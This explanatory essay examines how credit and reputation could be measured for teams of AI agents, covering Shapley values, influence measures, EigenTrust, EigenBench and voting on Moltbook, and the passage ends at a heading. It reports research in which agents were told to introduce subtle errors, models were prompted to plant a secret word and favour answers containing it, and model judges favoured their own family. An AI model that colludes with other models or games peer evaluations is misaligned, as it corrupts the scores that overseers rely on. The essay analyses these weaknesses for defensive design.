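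Jiang and Zhu's own method avoids reruns. A language model takes each rubric point that the final answer satisfied and traces it back to the statements it came from. Suppose one agent finds the key evidence, another rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original evidence. The finder and the writer share the credit equally, and the rewriter gets none. On the medical questions, this method reached a correlation of 0.814 using a seventh of the model calls. Jiang and colleagues found that one recurring cause of its worst errors was that it missed alternative routes to the same result. A counterfactual matters most in those cases, as with coders A and B.

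### The missing outcome

All these calculations need someone to supply v, which was a count of files in the coding example and a rubric score in the medical one. A company that had such a number for its whole product would already have an explicit reward for the team, and Shapley values would turn it into one for each agent. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses Shapley-based credit in this way to train teams of language models, and reports average gains of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent methods on four benchmarks.

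The company in our example has no such number, and its records may conflict. The counterfactual formulas work well for dividing a result, but they don't help anyone decide what counts as a result.

Wikipedia offers a partial substitute. Its editors grade articles from stub (a few sentences) to featured article, and the Wikimedia Foundation's ORES service used such grades to train a model that predicts the grade of any version of an article. Suppose we number the grades from 0 to 5, and the model predicts 2.1 for a page before A's edit and 2.6 after it. A's edit then scores 0.5, and we don't have to wait to see whether anyone keeps or undoes it.

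I think this is useful but doesn't solve the problem. The model relies heavily on visible features such as length, headings and references, so it can detect a missing reference more easily than a false one. It also compares the page after the edit with the page before, rather than with the page as it would have become without A. If another editor was about to add the same paragraph, A's edit made little difference. The standard of quality comes from human graders, and the model extends their judgements to pages they never graded, which creates a reward signal even if nobody intended one.

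### Influence on other agents

Another approach gives up on the outcome and looks at how an agent changes what the others do. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the influence of agent k at one moment as

Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents j. The first term inside the brackets gives j's probabilities for its next action aⱼ, given what it sees (sⱼ) and what k has just done (aₖ). The second term averages j's probabilities over all the actions k might have taken instead. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more.

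Suppose B runs the tests before committing code half the time on average, but 90% of the time after a particular message from A. The message's influence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If the message instead makes B run the tests only 10% of the time, its influence is again about 0.53 bits. The formula measures how much A changed B's behavior, so here a helpful message and a harmful one get the same score.

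Jaques and colleagues used influence as an extra reward in training, and it often produced cooperation. They put five agents in two simulated games where each agent earns a point for every apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone cleans a river, and an agent can't collect apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when agents strip an area bare. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training.

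| What the agents' training rewarded | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Own reward, with a penalty for inequality (earlier work) | 275 | 750 |
| Own reward plus influence through actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Own reward, with influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Own reward plus influence, which each agent estimates for itself | 392 | 588 |

In one Cleanup run, the influential agent moved only when it was going for an apple, so agents that couldn't see the apples could tell from its movements whether there were any. In a separate test, one agent could open a box that trapped another, but gained no apples by doing so. Agents trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of trials, while agents trained only on their own reward never did.

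The box test offers limited reassurance because freeing the other agent was the only way to have a large effect on it. Locking the other agent in, if that had been possible, would also have changed that agent's behaviour a lot. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others non-cooperatively.

They argue that messages are safer than actions in this respect, because a listener can ignore a message that doesn't help it. The evidence partly supports them. Across 100 training set-ups, agents that changed their behaviour more often in response to messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But those listeners were learning from the apples they collected themselves, and they met the same speakers repeatedly, so a speaker that misled them would have lost its influence. Language-model agents working in a code base may have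 no comparable way to find out that a message made them do worse.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) measures the part of an action's effect on an outcome that passes through other agents. It simulates a hospital where an AI recommends one of eight treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can overrule the AI. The AI and clinician succeed if the patient survives 20 rounds or leaves the hospital sooner.

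After a failure, we can ask whether a different recommendation from the AI would have saved the patient. But it might have worked only because it prompted the clinician to act differently. To isolate the effect of the clinician's response, the researchers simulated the case with the new recommendation and recorded what the clinician did. They then simulated it again with the AI's original actions and the clinician's new ones. They did this for changes to the AI's actions that would have turned a failure into a success at least 80% of the time. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, the clinician's new response alone raised the chance of success by more than 75 percentage points for close to 40% of these changes.

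Scoring agent F requires this sort of analysis because F's whole effect on the product passed through A's commit. The analysis can distinguish help from harm because it tracks whether the patient recovers. But it requires data on that outcome, as well as a causal model of the setting and assumptions about how chance enters it. When Triantafyllou and colleagues deliberately violated one of those assumptions in a simpler simulation, some of their estimates became much worse.

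Related work looks at empowerment, which measures how much an agent can affect its environment. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained helpers to give another agent more choices without telling the helpers that agent's goal. But more choice isn't always useful. Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of two players who must both reach a star. One player can give the other more options by unlocking irrelevant cells, but unlocking the direct path also makes the other surer of where to go.

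They therefore credit an agent for making its teammates more certain. They measure certainty as log|A| − H, where |A| is the number of actions available and H is the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. An agent with four equally likely moves has a certainty of 0 bits. If a teammate opens a door and the probability of one move rises to 85%, with 5% for each of the others, the agent's certainty rises to 1.15 bits and the teammate gets credit for the increase. The method applies the agents' actions in a random order and averages each action's effects on the agents still to act, much as a Shapley value does. It requires the agents' action probabilities but no reward.

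Selmonaj and colleagues compared this credit with the agents' value functions, which are learned estimates of future reward. In a game where agents had to surround an apple and pick it up together, certainty and value rose together. In a game of tag, the prey became more certain that it should flee as predators closed in, but its estimated future reward fell. They conclude that their certainty measure "may signal both positive and negative contributions". In simulated football, teammates made the player with the ball more certain just before one goal, but averaged over 50 matches, no group of players had a noticeable effect on that player's certainty.

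The agents in these tests had also learned from explicit rewards beforehand. When an agent has learned which moves lead to apples, its certainty is a reasonable sign that it will do well. Without that training, certainty might mean very little, and a language model can be certain and wrong. So I don't think measuring influence is enough to tell help from harm. Someone also has to know what the influenced agents ought to be doing, or at least what they want.

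The size of an agent's contribution also doesn't fully predict how much damage it could do. Jiang and colleagues fed false information into four other kinds of workflow through one agent at a time. Agents that had contributed more usually caused larger losses, but some that had contributed little could bring down the whole system.

### Reputation layers for teams of language models

Several groups have built reputation scores into teams of language-model agents. The scores determine whose answer counts for more or who gets the next task, so their source is important to our company.

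Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, give every agent a credibility score, initially 0.5. The team answers a question, and the system assigns the answer a reward r between −1 and 1. It then updates each agent's score by the rule

new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × r)

where η sets the speed of learning. If the agents work separately, the contribution is a Shapley value. If they talk to one another, a language model reads the conversation and estimates each agent's share. Ebrahimi and colleagues note that a high contribution may be a harmful one. The reward has to tell the two apart, and it comes from a known correct answer or from a judge outside the team.

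The published examples fit a slightly different rule, which counts only the difference between an agent's contribution and an equal share (0.2 in a team of five). In one example, the team answered C when the correct answer was B. The judge assigned contributions of 0.4 to two agents, whose scores fell by about 2%, and 0 to two others, whose scores rose by about 2%. The fifth agent had answered C throughout. The judge gave it exactly 0.2, so its score, the highest in the team, didn't change.

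For the main experiment, the researchers built teams of five agents and instructed three of them to introduce subtle errors. The agents ran on small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and a stronger model, GPT-4o mini, was the judge. A coordinating model combined the answers with or without the credibility scores. With Llama 3.2 agents arranged in a chain, the scores raised accuracy by 20 points to 43% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. With Qwen 2.5 agents and random links between them, accuracy rose by 10.5 points to 75.5%. Most gains across the four benchmarks were between 5 and 26 points. The largest was 51 points, and in one case accuracy fell by 7 points, although the paper's text describes gains of 6 to 30 points in all cases.

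The baseline in those comparisons was a coordinator that knew nothing about the agents' records. A simple majority vote did better than credibility scoring on GSM8K, even though most of the agents were meant to sabotage the answer. The saboteurs sometimes switched to the correct answer during the discussion. Llama agents that never talked to one another also did better on GSM8K, at 57.6%, and there the scores added only 3.6 points.

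The results depended heavily on the judge. When Ebrahimi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, the Qwen team's accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 54%. On a sample of 50 programming problems, GPT-4o mini often rewarded code that didn't work, even though it had a reference solution and a set of tests. Teams with credibility scores solved 12% or 16% of these problems, compared with 32% for a single agent before any discussion. The models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and a current judge would presumably do better. But the researchers point out that if the judge is that much better than the team, it might be simpler to give the judge the task.

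*DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026) calculates reputation from whether an agent completed its task, how well its output passed checks such as tests, how far it overran its deadline, and a quality score from GPT-4o. It also adds points for how closely the agent's listed skills match the task, so part of the reputation doesn't depend on the work. In five simulated runs of 150 tasks with 19 agents, choosing agents by skill alone gave a success rate of 89.1%. Adding reputation raised it to 90.4%, a gain smaller than the usual variation between runs. The full system, which also tracked workload, incentives and suspicious behaviour, reached 93.3%.

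*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps the reputations of GPT-4 agents on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. This protects the scores from tampering, but they still come from a separate evaluation of how well each agent performed. In all three systems, somebody grades the result and the reputation layer stores the grades. That can be a sensible way to run a team, but it still relies on an explicit reward, in the form of the grade.

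*DRF* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents the system most like a wiki or an auction site. Its agents rate one another's solutions, and an agent's reputation rises if its average rating reaches a threshold and falls if it doesn't. The designer chooses the threshold, but the ratings come from other participants, so the reputation is user-driven. One formula seems to contain a mistake. An agent below the threshold loses reputation in proportion to its rating, so it loses less for a terrible solution than for a mediocre one, although Lou and colleagues say they want the reverse.

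Ratings from agents with better reputations also count more, with weights proportional to e^r, where r is the rater's reputation. If reputations stay between 0 and 1, as the update rules suggest, the most trusted agent's rating counts at most 2.7 times as much as the least trusted agent's.

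## Weighting each judge by the judge's own score

Giving more weight to ratings from good agents is circular, because the company collects the ratings to find out which agents are good. A contributor's score depends on the scores of its judges, but in a team like this one the judges are also contributors, and their scores depend on other judges. WikiTrust avoids the circularity by using the judge's score at the time of the edit, whereas a fixpoint system such as EigenTrust solves for all the scores at once.

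### Finding scores that agree with one another

Suppose agents A, B and C review one another's code, and each divides one unit of trust between the other two.

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gives | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B gives | 0.8 | – | 0.2 |
| C gives | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

One way to find the scores is to start with a guess and correct it repeatedly. If everyone starts with a score of one third, the first round gives A 0.47, B 0.30 and C 0.23, which are the plain averages of the ratings. The second round uses those scores as weights and gives 0.38, 0.33 and 0.29, and the third gives 0.44, 0.31 and 0.26. The changes shrink each round until the scores settle at about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. Another round then leaves them unchanged. For A, for example, 0.8 × 0.315 + 0.6 × 0.270 = 0.414.

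Mathematicians call such a list of scores an eigenvector of the table, meaning that multiplying it by the table gives the same list times a constant, which here is 1. The three agents rank in the same order as under plain averaging, but A's lead is smaller because A's high score gives extra weight to A's ratings, which can only benefit B and C.

Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, applied this idea in 2003 to networks where people download files from one another's computers and some participants serve fakes. Their equation is

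t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p

The list t holds the scores, which add up to 1. C is the table of trust, where cᵢⱼ is the share of participant i's trust that goes to participant j. The ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns so that the multiplication adds up the trust each participant receives. The list p gives each participant's share of the standing that comes from outside the ratings, and a is the fraction of all trust that returns to participants in those shares every round. In the example above, a = 0.

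To fill in the table, EigenTrust subtracts i's bad experiences with j from the good ones, replaces any negative result with zero, and divides by the sum of i's results. If B has kept ten of A's changes and undone two, and has kept three of C's and undone one, the differences are 8 and 2, so A scores 0.8 and C scores 0.2. The division stops participants from gaining influence by giving enormous ratings, but the method also discards information. An agent that B has never met and an agent whose every change B has undone both get zero. Since the scores always add up to 1, three terrible agents would share the same total as three excellent ones.

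*TrustFlow* (2026), a proposal for marketplaces of AI agents, gives each agent a separate reputation for each topic and lets moderation flags count as negative trust. This is meant to capture some of the information that a single positive number leaves out.

### A closed pair

Now suppose A moves 0.1 of its trust to a new agent, D, and gives B and C 0.45 each. D and a fifth agent, E, rate only each other. With a = 0, A passes a tenth of its score to D in every round, and none of it comes back. The scores of A, B and C gradually fall toward zero, and D and E end up with all the trust, although their only outside approval was A's 0.1.

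If a is 0.2 and all the returned trust goes to A, the pair loses a fifth of its score each round and gains 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, of A's score. The loss and gain balance when the pair's score is 0.4 times A's. The full solution is 0.43 for A, 0.21 for B, 0.19 for C, 0.09 for D and 0.08 for E, so the pair, D and E, has 17% of the total.

Participants like A in this calculation are called pre-trusted. How much they help depends on a and on who they are:

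| Share returned (a) | Who receives it | What D and E hold together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 100% |
| 0.1 | A | 30% |
| 0.2 | A | 17% |
| 0.5 | A | 6% |
| 0.2 | All five equally | 48% |
| 0.2 | D | 100% |

When a is 0.5, D and E have almost no trust, but A has 61% of it, so the ranking mostly repeats the company's prior opinion of A. Sharing the returned trust equally among all the agents fails because D and E get two fifths of it, and they could get more by registering allied agents. If the company mistakenly trusts D, the honest agents get exactly zero.

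Kamvar and colleagues call pre-trusted participants "essential" and warn that they must not include any member of a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers or the first people to join it, who have less reason to wreck it. They leave better ways of choosing these participants to later research.

In the company's code base, the obvious candidates are its own engineers, or an agent whose work and reviews the engineers have checked at length. Either choice brings in a judgement from outside the ratings, which the eigenvector was supposed to make unnecessary. But the company only has to vouch for one or two judges, which is much less work than grading every change, and the other scores can then be calculated from the ratings. It should vouch for the judges' reviewing as well as their code, because D and E got their 17% entirely through A's one lapse in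 reviewing.

### The file-sharing simulations

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on simulated networks, usually with 63 well-behaved participants, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of malicious ones. Well-behaved participants passed on a fake file by mistake 5% of the time. When several participants offered a file, the downloader chose among them with probabilities proportional to their scores, except for a 10% chance of trying one with a score of zero. Without that exception, newcomers might never have been able to earn a score.

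When 40% of the network was a ring of malicious participants who always served fakes and praised one another, about 87% of downloads were fake if people chose sources at random and about 10% if they used the scores. The scores worked about as well when the malicious participants acted alone. But without the pre-trusted participants, the ring's scores rose sharply, as D and E's did.

Attackers did better when they also served real files. In one test with 20 malicious participants and 53 good ones, the attackers did best by serving real files half the time, which made 28% of all downloads fake. Attackers could also divide the work. Some, whom Kamvar and colleagues call spies, served only real files, so their own files gave no sign of the attack. They gave all the trust they earned to partners who served only fakes. Together they could place 5,000 fake files by serving about 400 real ones, compared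 with more than 1,000 when each attacker served both kinds.

EigenTrust also can't deal with a participant who sends one virus in every hundred files and behaves perfectly otherwise. Kamvar and colleagues admit this and say it matters more when people share programs, as the company's agents do, than when they share music.

Another simulation had 20 good participants and no attackers. Downloaders always chose the source with the highest score, which then collected more good ratings and so more downloads. A different participant came out on top in each run, so the winner's score mainly reflected early luck. Choosing sources with probabilities proportional to their scores mostly fixed this. A company that always gave the next task to its top-ranked agent would recreate the problem.

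Advogato, a community site for free-software developers that the programmer Raph Levien launched in 1999, used a related idea a few years before EigenTrust. Members certified one another, and the site calculated everyone's standing relative to a "seed" of trusted accounts. Levien thought his method was very similar to PageRank. Some controversial members still earned the right to post on the front page, and critics took this as proof that the method had failed. But the certifications were not meant to keep out cranks, and a crank whom respected developers certified as a developer had passed the site's test.

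### A majority that approves of itself

In *Eigenmorality* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defines a moral person in the same circular way, as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. Everyone begins with equal moral credit. A player then gains credit by cooperating with others, and gains more when those others have more credit.

In EigenTrust, B's score depends on how others rate B, but here it depends on how B treats others. In a code base, EigenTrust would score an agent by which agents keep its changes, while this method would score it by which agents' changes it keeps.

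Singer-Clark (2014), in *Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players*, tried the idea on computer programs that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against each other. He measured how often each program cooperated with each other program and calculated two scores from the resulting table. "Eigenjesus" counts cooperation from 0 to 1, so cooperating never lowers a program's score. "Eigenmoses" counts it from −1 to 1, which rewards a program for punishing bad players and penalises it for cooperating with them.

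*Calculate Morality Metrics*, part of the documentation for Axelrod, a software library for such tournaments, gives the scores for a small example with four programs. Tit for Tat cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move, and Grudger cooperates until its opponent defects once.

| Program | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always defects | 0 | −0.37 |
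| Tit for Tat | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The program that always cooperates scores lower under eigenmoses because it keeps cooperating with the defector. Aaronson reports that in Singer-Clark's larger tournament, unconditional cooperation came first under eigenjesus but below the median under eigenmoses. Tit for Two Tats, a more forgiving version of Tit for Tat, won under eigenmoses, while Tit for Tat came sixth. Unconditional defection came last under both. These rankings fit ordinary moral intuition fairly well, but someone had to decide whether cooperating with a defector should lower a program's score, and Aaronson accepts that this choice is a moral judgement.

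He also gives a case where both scores produce badly wrong results. Suppose 98% of players are always nice to one another and always cruel to the other 2%, whom they recognise by some trivial feature. The 2% are nice to one another and cruel to the majority in return. By both scores, the majority is almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil. The computer scientist Luca Trevisan pointed out that the calculation can't distinguish a crime syndicate that people hate for its crimes from an equally large ethnic minority that they hate for being different.

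EigenTrust has the same weakness. If five of the company's six agents approve only one another's changes and keep undoing F's, F's score is zero, even if F is the only agent that has understood the problem. Weighting makes this worse for F, because under a plain average F's ratings would still count for a sixth of the total. Pre-trusted participants help only if they recognize that F is right.

Aaronson proposes fixing this by taking credit from a player only for defecting first against someone it had no good reason to think immoral. The tournament table contains no dates, but the company could use the dates in version control to check whether F made the first revert. It would still have to decide whether that revert was justified.

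Rahul, a reader of Aaronson's essay, objected that if people declared their trust in one another only to feed a ranking, they could first pick the result they wanted and then declare whatever trust would produce it. PageRank works because people mostly link to web pages for other reasons, such as finding them useful. This is a good reason to fill the EigenTrust table from edits. When B keeps A's function because B's own code calls it, B's reason has nothing to do with A's score. Ratings given only to feed a ranking are easier to give dishonestly, as are votes that agents can cast without giving anything up, such as those on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

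### Language models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses EigenTrust to rank language models by how well they follow a set of values. The models judge one another against a written "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as kindness, and the method combines their judgements without needing correct answers.

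The program picks a scenario, usually a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and asks two models to respond. A third model, the judge, reads the constitution, writes a reflection on each answer, then chooses the better one on each criterion or declares a tie. It does this twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, and if its verdicts contradict each other, the program records a tie. The program doesn't show the constitution to the models that answer or tell the judge which models wrote the answers. In one example, the question was how humans will become extinct. DeepSeek v3 joked that they would trip over their own shoelaces, Grok 4 gave a gentler answer, and Claude 4 Sonnet, as the judge, preferred Grok's for its compassion.

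A statistical model called Bradley-Terry-Davidson turns these choices into trust. Like Elo, it gives each contestant a strength, but here each judge i has its own strength sᵢⱼ for each model j. The chances that judge i prefers j, prefers k or declares a tie are in the proportions

sᵢⱼ : sᵢₖ : λᵢ√(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ)

where λᵢ reflects how readily judge i declares ties. If the strengths are 4 and 1 and λᵢ is 1, the proportions are 4 : 1 : 2, so j wins four times in seven. To allow for judges who read "kindness" differently, the strength itself is

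sᵢⱼ = exp(uᵢ · vⱼ)

where vⱼ is a list of numbers describing how model j behaves and uᵢ is a list describing how much judge i cares about each aspect of that behaviour.

Model i's trust in j is then roughly the chance that i would pick j's answer as the best, with ties split evenly. If the example above had only two models, j would get 4/7 plus half of 2/7, or 5/7, and k would get 2/7. EigenTrust finds the consistent scores tⱼ. The formula 1500 + 400 log₁₀(Ntⱼ) then puts them on an Elo-like scale, where N is the number of models and 1500 means an equal share of the trust.

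For the main test, Chang and colleagues used 1,000 scenarios, eight models from 2025 and around 30,000 comparisons per constitution. They also asked each model to rate itself from 1 to 7.

| Model | Kindness | Own rating for kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 7.00 | 1505 | 1530 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 7.00 | 1452 | 1526 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 6.13 | 1520 | 1482 |
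| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 6.88 | 1439 | 1603 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 6.50 | 1505 | 1450 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 7.00 | 1529 | 1426 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 6.25 | 1516 | 1435 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 6.50 | 1514 | 1472 |

Self-ratings predicted the rankings poorly. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness and came sixth, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest rating and came third. The constitutions also produced quite different rankings, so the scores measure more than which model writes the most impressive answers.

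Instructions affected the scores more than the choice of model did. Chang and colleagues gave five models five sets of instructions each, for example to be empathetic or to act as a utilitarian, and ranked all 25 combinations for kindness. The instructions accounted for 79% of the variance in the scores and the model for 21%. The method also detected deliberate training. A small Llama model scored 1426 on a constitution about being loving, the lowest of six, but a version that researchers had trained on that constitution scored 1573.

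The wording of the constitution had little effect on the scores. When five models each wrote their own version of the conservatism constitution, no model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points, and no model seemed to gain from its own wording. The choice of scenarios had a larger effect. Chang and colleagues describe the scores as relatively consistent across three sets of scenarios, but the ranking of five models changed between two of the sets. GPT 4.1 fell from third on the Reddit questions to last on prompts that volunteers had written for chatbots, while Grok 4 rose from fourth to second.

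### Checks against people and correct answers

Seven people, including some of the paper's authors, judged the eight models on the same kindness criteria. Chang and colleagues measured the distance between two judges by adding up the differences in the trust they gave each model. The distance ranges from 0, for identical trust, to 2. It averaged 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate one another's.

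The published formula for the human average includes each person's distance from themselves, which is always zero. Without those seven zeros, the average would be about 0.37, which would make the models look even better. But a distance of 0.31 isn't very close, since by the same measure the final kindness scores are only about 0.19 from a ranking in which all eight models tie. Each person also judged only about 50 scenarios, so some of the distance between people is probably noise.

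Chang and colleagues also added human judges to the calculation. In each round, it distributes a fixed share of the trust according to the human judges' ratings, which makes people the pre-trusted participants. With six models and two people, the scores from the models alone generally fell between those the two people would have given. The company could do the same with two of its engineers, who would need to review only a sample of the work.

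In a further test, the researchers replaced the values with GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's choices without seeing the correct answers. The resulting ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.77 with the ranking by accuracy and put 12 of the 105 pairs of models in the wrong order. Qwen3 Next, the fourth most accurate model, came first, and Kimi K2, the third most accurate, came eighth.

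That is far better than chance, but we can learn little from it about whether weighting the judges helps. The highest trust score in the GPQA test was 0.076 and the lowest was 0.048, so GPT 3.5 Turbo, which got 31% of the questions right, had more than 60% as much weight as the top-ranked judge. In the kindness test, the most trusted judge had about twice the weight of the least trusted. With weights this even, a plain average of the ratings would probably have given a similar ranking.

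### Judges that favour their own group

A developer could try to cheat in EigenBench by training its models to put a secret signal in their answers and to prefer any answer that contains it. Chang and colleagues call this the greenbeard effect, after the idea in evolutionary biology that individuals may recognise and help others with the same visible trait. They started with three honest versions of GPT 4.1 Mini and added as many as five instructed to use the word "plebeian" and to favour answers containing it.

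The cheats' scores climbed rapidly as their number grew. The three honest versions' scores barely moved, even when the cheats outnumbered them. But Chang and colleagues had fixed the average of those three scores, so this shows only that the honest versions kept their positions relative to one another. The cheats sometimes disobeyed their instructions. Chang and colleagues expect that cheats given a more forceful prompt would dominate the ranking once they were a majority, as the calculation for D and E would predict. The test included no pre-trusted judges.

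Models can favour answers from their own family without being instructed to. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of openly available models judge one another's answers in 9,312 trials. They compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, because a judge that often prefers its own family may simply belong to the family with the best answers. Support for a family was 6.7 percentage points higher on average when the judge belonged to it, and the effect was positive in all four families. Text from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and allowing for this removed 61% of the effect.

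Other studies mostly agree that judges favor models from their own family, but they differ on how much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges of medical answers ranked those from their own family 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found only modest leniency, which didn't substantially change the comparison between models. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but none in Llama or Mistral.

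A mild preference of this kind does limited damage under EigenTrust. Suppose four of the company's agents run on one model and two on another, and all six do equally good work. Every judge gives agents on its own model 1.3 times as much trust as the others, roughly the effect that Awuni and colleagues measured. Each agent in the larger group then scores about 9% more than each agent in the smaller one, compared with 8% under a plain average. The weighting adds very little here, but it becomes dangerous when the judges in a group give nearly all their trust to agents in that group.

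### Do better contributors judge better?

EigenTrust weights judges by the quality of their own work, so it relies on good contributors also being good judges. Kamvar and colleagues assumed that people who are honest about files are likely to be honest in their ratings. Chang and colleagues stated the assumption for EigenBench in their conference talk: "kinder models are also better judges of kindness". They are more careful in their paper, where they write that the premise probably depends on the trait, since plainspoken models may not be better at recognising plain speech.

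*Notes on EigenBench*, a reader's commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes a case where the premise could fail. An excessively compliant model might be a poor judge of excessive compliance, because it tends to give whatever rating the question seems to invite. A more sophisticated model without the trait could recognise it easily.

Some direct evidence suggests that more able models are also better judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that models' accuracy in solving problems correlated with their accuracy in judging answers, at 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by their answers to open-ended requests and again by their judgements, and found correlations of 0.84 and 0.97 between the rankings on two benchmarks.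 But GPT-4o set the standard for both rankings, so a model with similar preferences would have done well in each. The researchers had also dropped more than half of the comparisons because GPT-4o's verdict changed when the answers swapped places, and the correlations were much lower without that step.

*Do Before You Judge* (2025) found only a weak link between answering well and judging well under the usual procedure, but a strong one when judges could refer to their own answers. This suggests that an agent's skill improves its reviews mainly when it works through the problem first, which an agent skimming a colleague's change may not do.

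None of these studies tests whether a well-behaved model judges honestly. The spies in Kamvar and colleagues' simulations did faultless work and used the trust they earned to promote bad files. No amount of evidence about skill would rule out such behavior. Something similar could happen less deliberately in the code base, where an agent might write excellent functions but approve everything it reviews.

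The eigenvector method can use a separate score for each job. CLEVER, a 1990s web-search project that inspired Aaronson, gave pages an "authority" score for links from good hubs and a "hub" score for links to good authorities. The company could similarly keep a separate reviewing score for each agent, based on how often the changes the agent approved later needed repair.

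## Whether AI agents give ratings worth counting

A reviewing score can separate careful judges from careless ones, but only if some of them look at the work. The calculations so far have assumed that judges do look, and that each judges independently. This is roughly true of people. There is now a good deal of evidence about AI agents, most of it from 2026, and much of it is discouraging.

### Votes among people

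A person who votes on a comment has usually read it, and may know something that other voters don't. A single vote carries little information, but if voters make different mistakes and don't look at the total before they vote, many of the mistakes cancel out when the votes are added up.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, measured how an early vote on a news site comment affects later ratings. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the site worked much like Reddit, and the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments an early vote up or down. An early upvote made later readers 32% more likely to rate the comment positively and raised its final score by 25% on average. Because the comments were chosen at random, better writing can't explain the difference.

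An early downvote had no such lasting effect. Some readers followed it and others corrected it, and *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) reports that the two reactions cancelled out. So people inflate scores by following one another, but they also correct some unfair ones.

### A forum where the voters are AI agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, copies the design of Reddit for AI agents, which people set up and which then post, comment and vote. Each agent has a public score called karma, a user-driven reputation that is meant to come from other agents' votes. For *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days.

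The agents wrote far more than they rated. Most comments (97.3%) and posts (53.9%) received no upvotes from any agent. Posts received 3.16 million upvotes but only 19,340 downvotes, and comments received 1,084 downvotes. On Reddit, 10–20% of votes are downvotes, according to figures that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite.

The lack of downvotes is probably worse for a reputation score than the low turnout. If nobody downvotes, a harmful post and an unnoticed one look the same. The ten authors with the most material that an automatic classifier labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

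Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that a post's length had almost no correlation with its upvotes (0.063). This isn't enough to support their conclusion that votes on Moltbook carry no signal about quality, since careful voters might like short and long posts equally. Testing that conclusion would require independent grades for a sample of posts. In their study of the comments, a classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they replied to. This finding is more informative, though it isn't direct evidence about votes.

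Karma had a further problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that the five accounts with the most karma got it from outside the normal voting. These accounts had written ten posts each on average but together held 551,000 points, roughly a sixth of the total. The top account had 235,000 points and four posts. The most popular post on the site got 7,858 upvotes, so posts alone can't account for that score.

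De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed Moltbook until October, when it had 4.2 million posts. Upvotes were now common, and 86% of posts with a comment had at least one upvote. Downvotes were still only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes. A post's upvotes had a rank correlation of 0.48 with its author's karma and 0.32 with its number of comments. Karma is largely a sum of past upvotes, so its correlation with upvotes could arise because agents vote for well-known authors or because some authors consistently write well.

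The public data can't show whether AI agents give ratings worth counting. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) points out that Moltbook publishes vote totals but not who cast the votes. Researchers therefore can't check whether some agents vote more carefully than others, or run EigenTrust, which requires data on who rated whom.

### What the agents had been told to do

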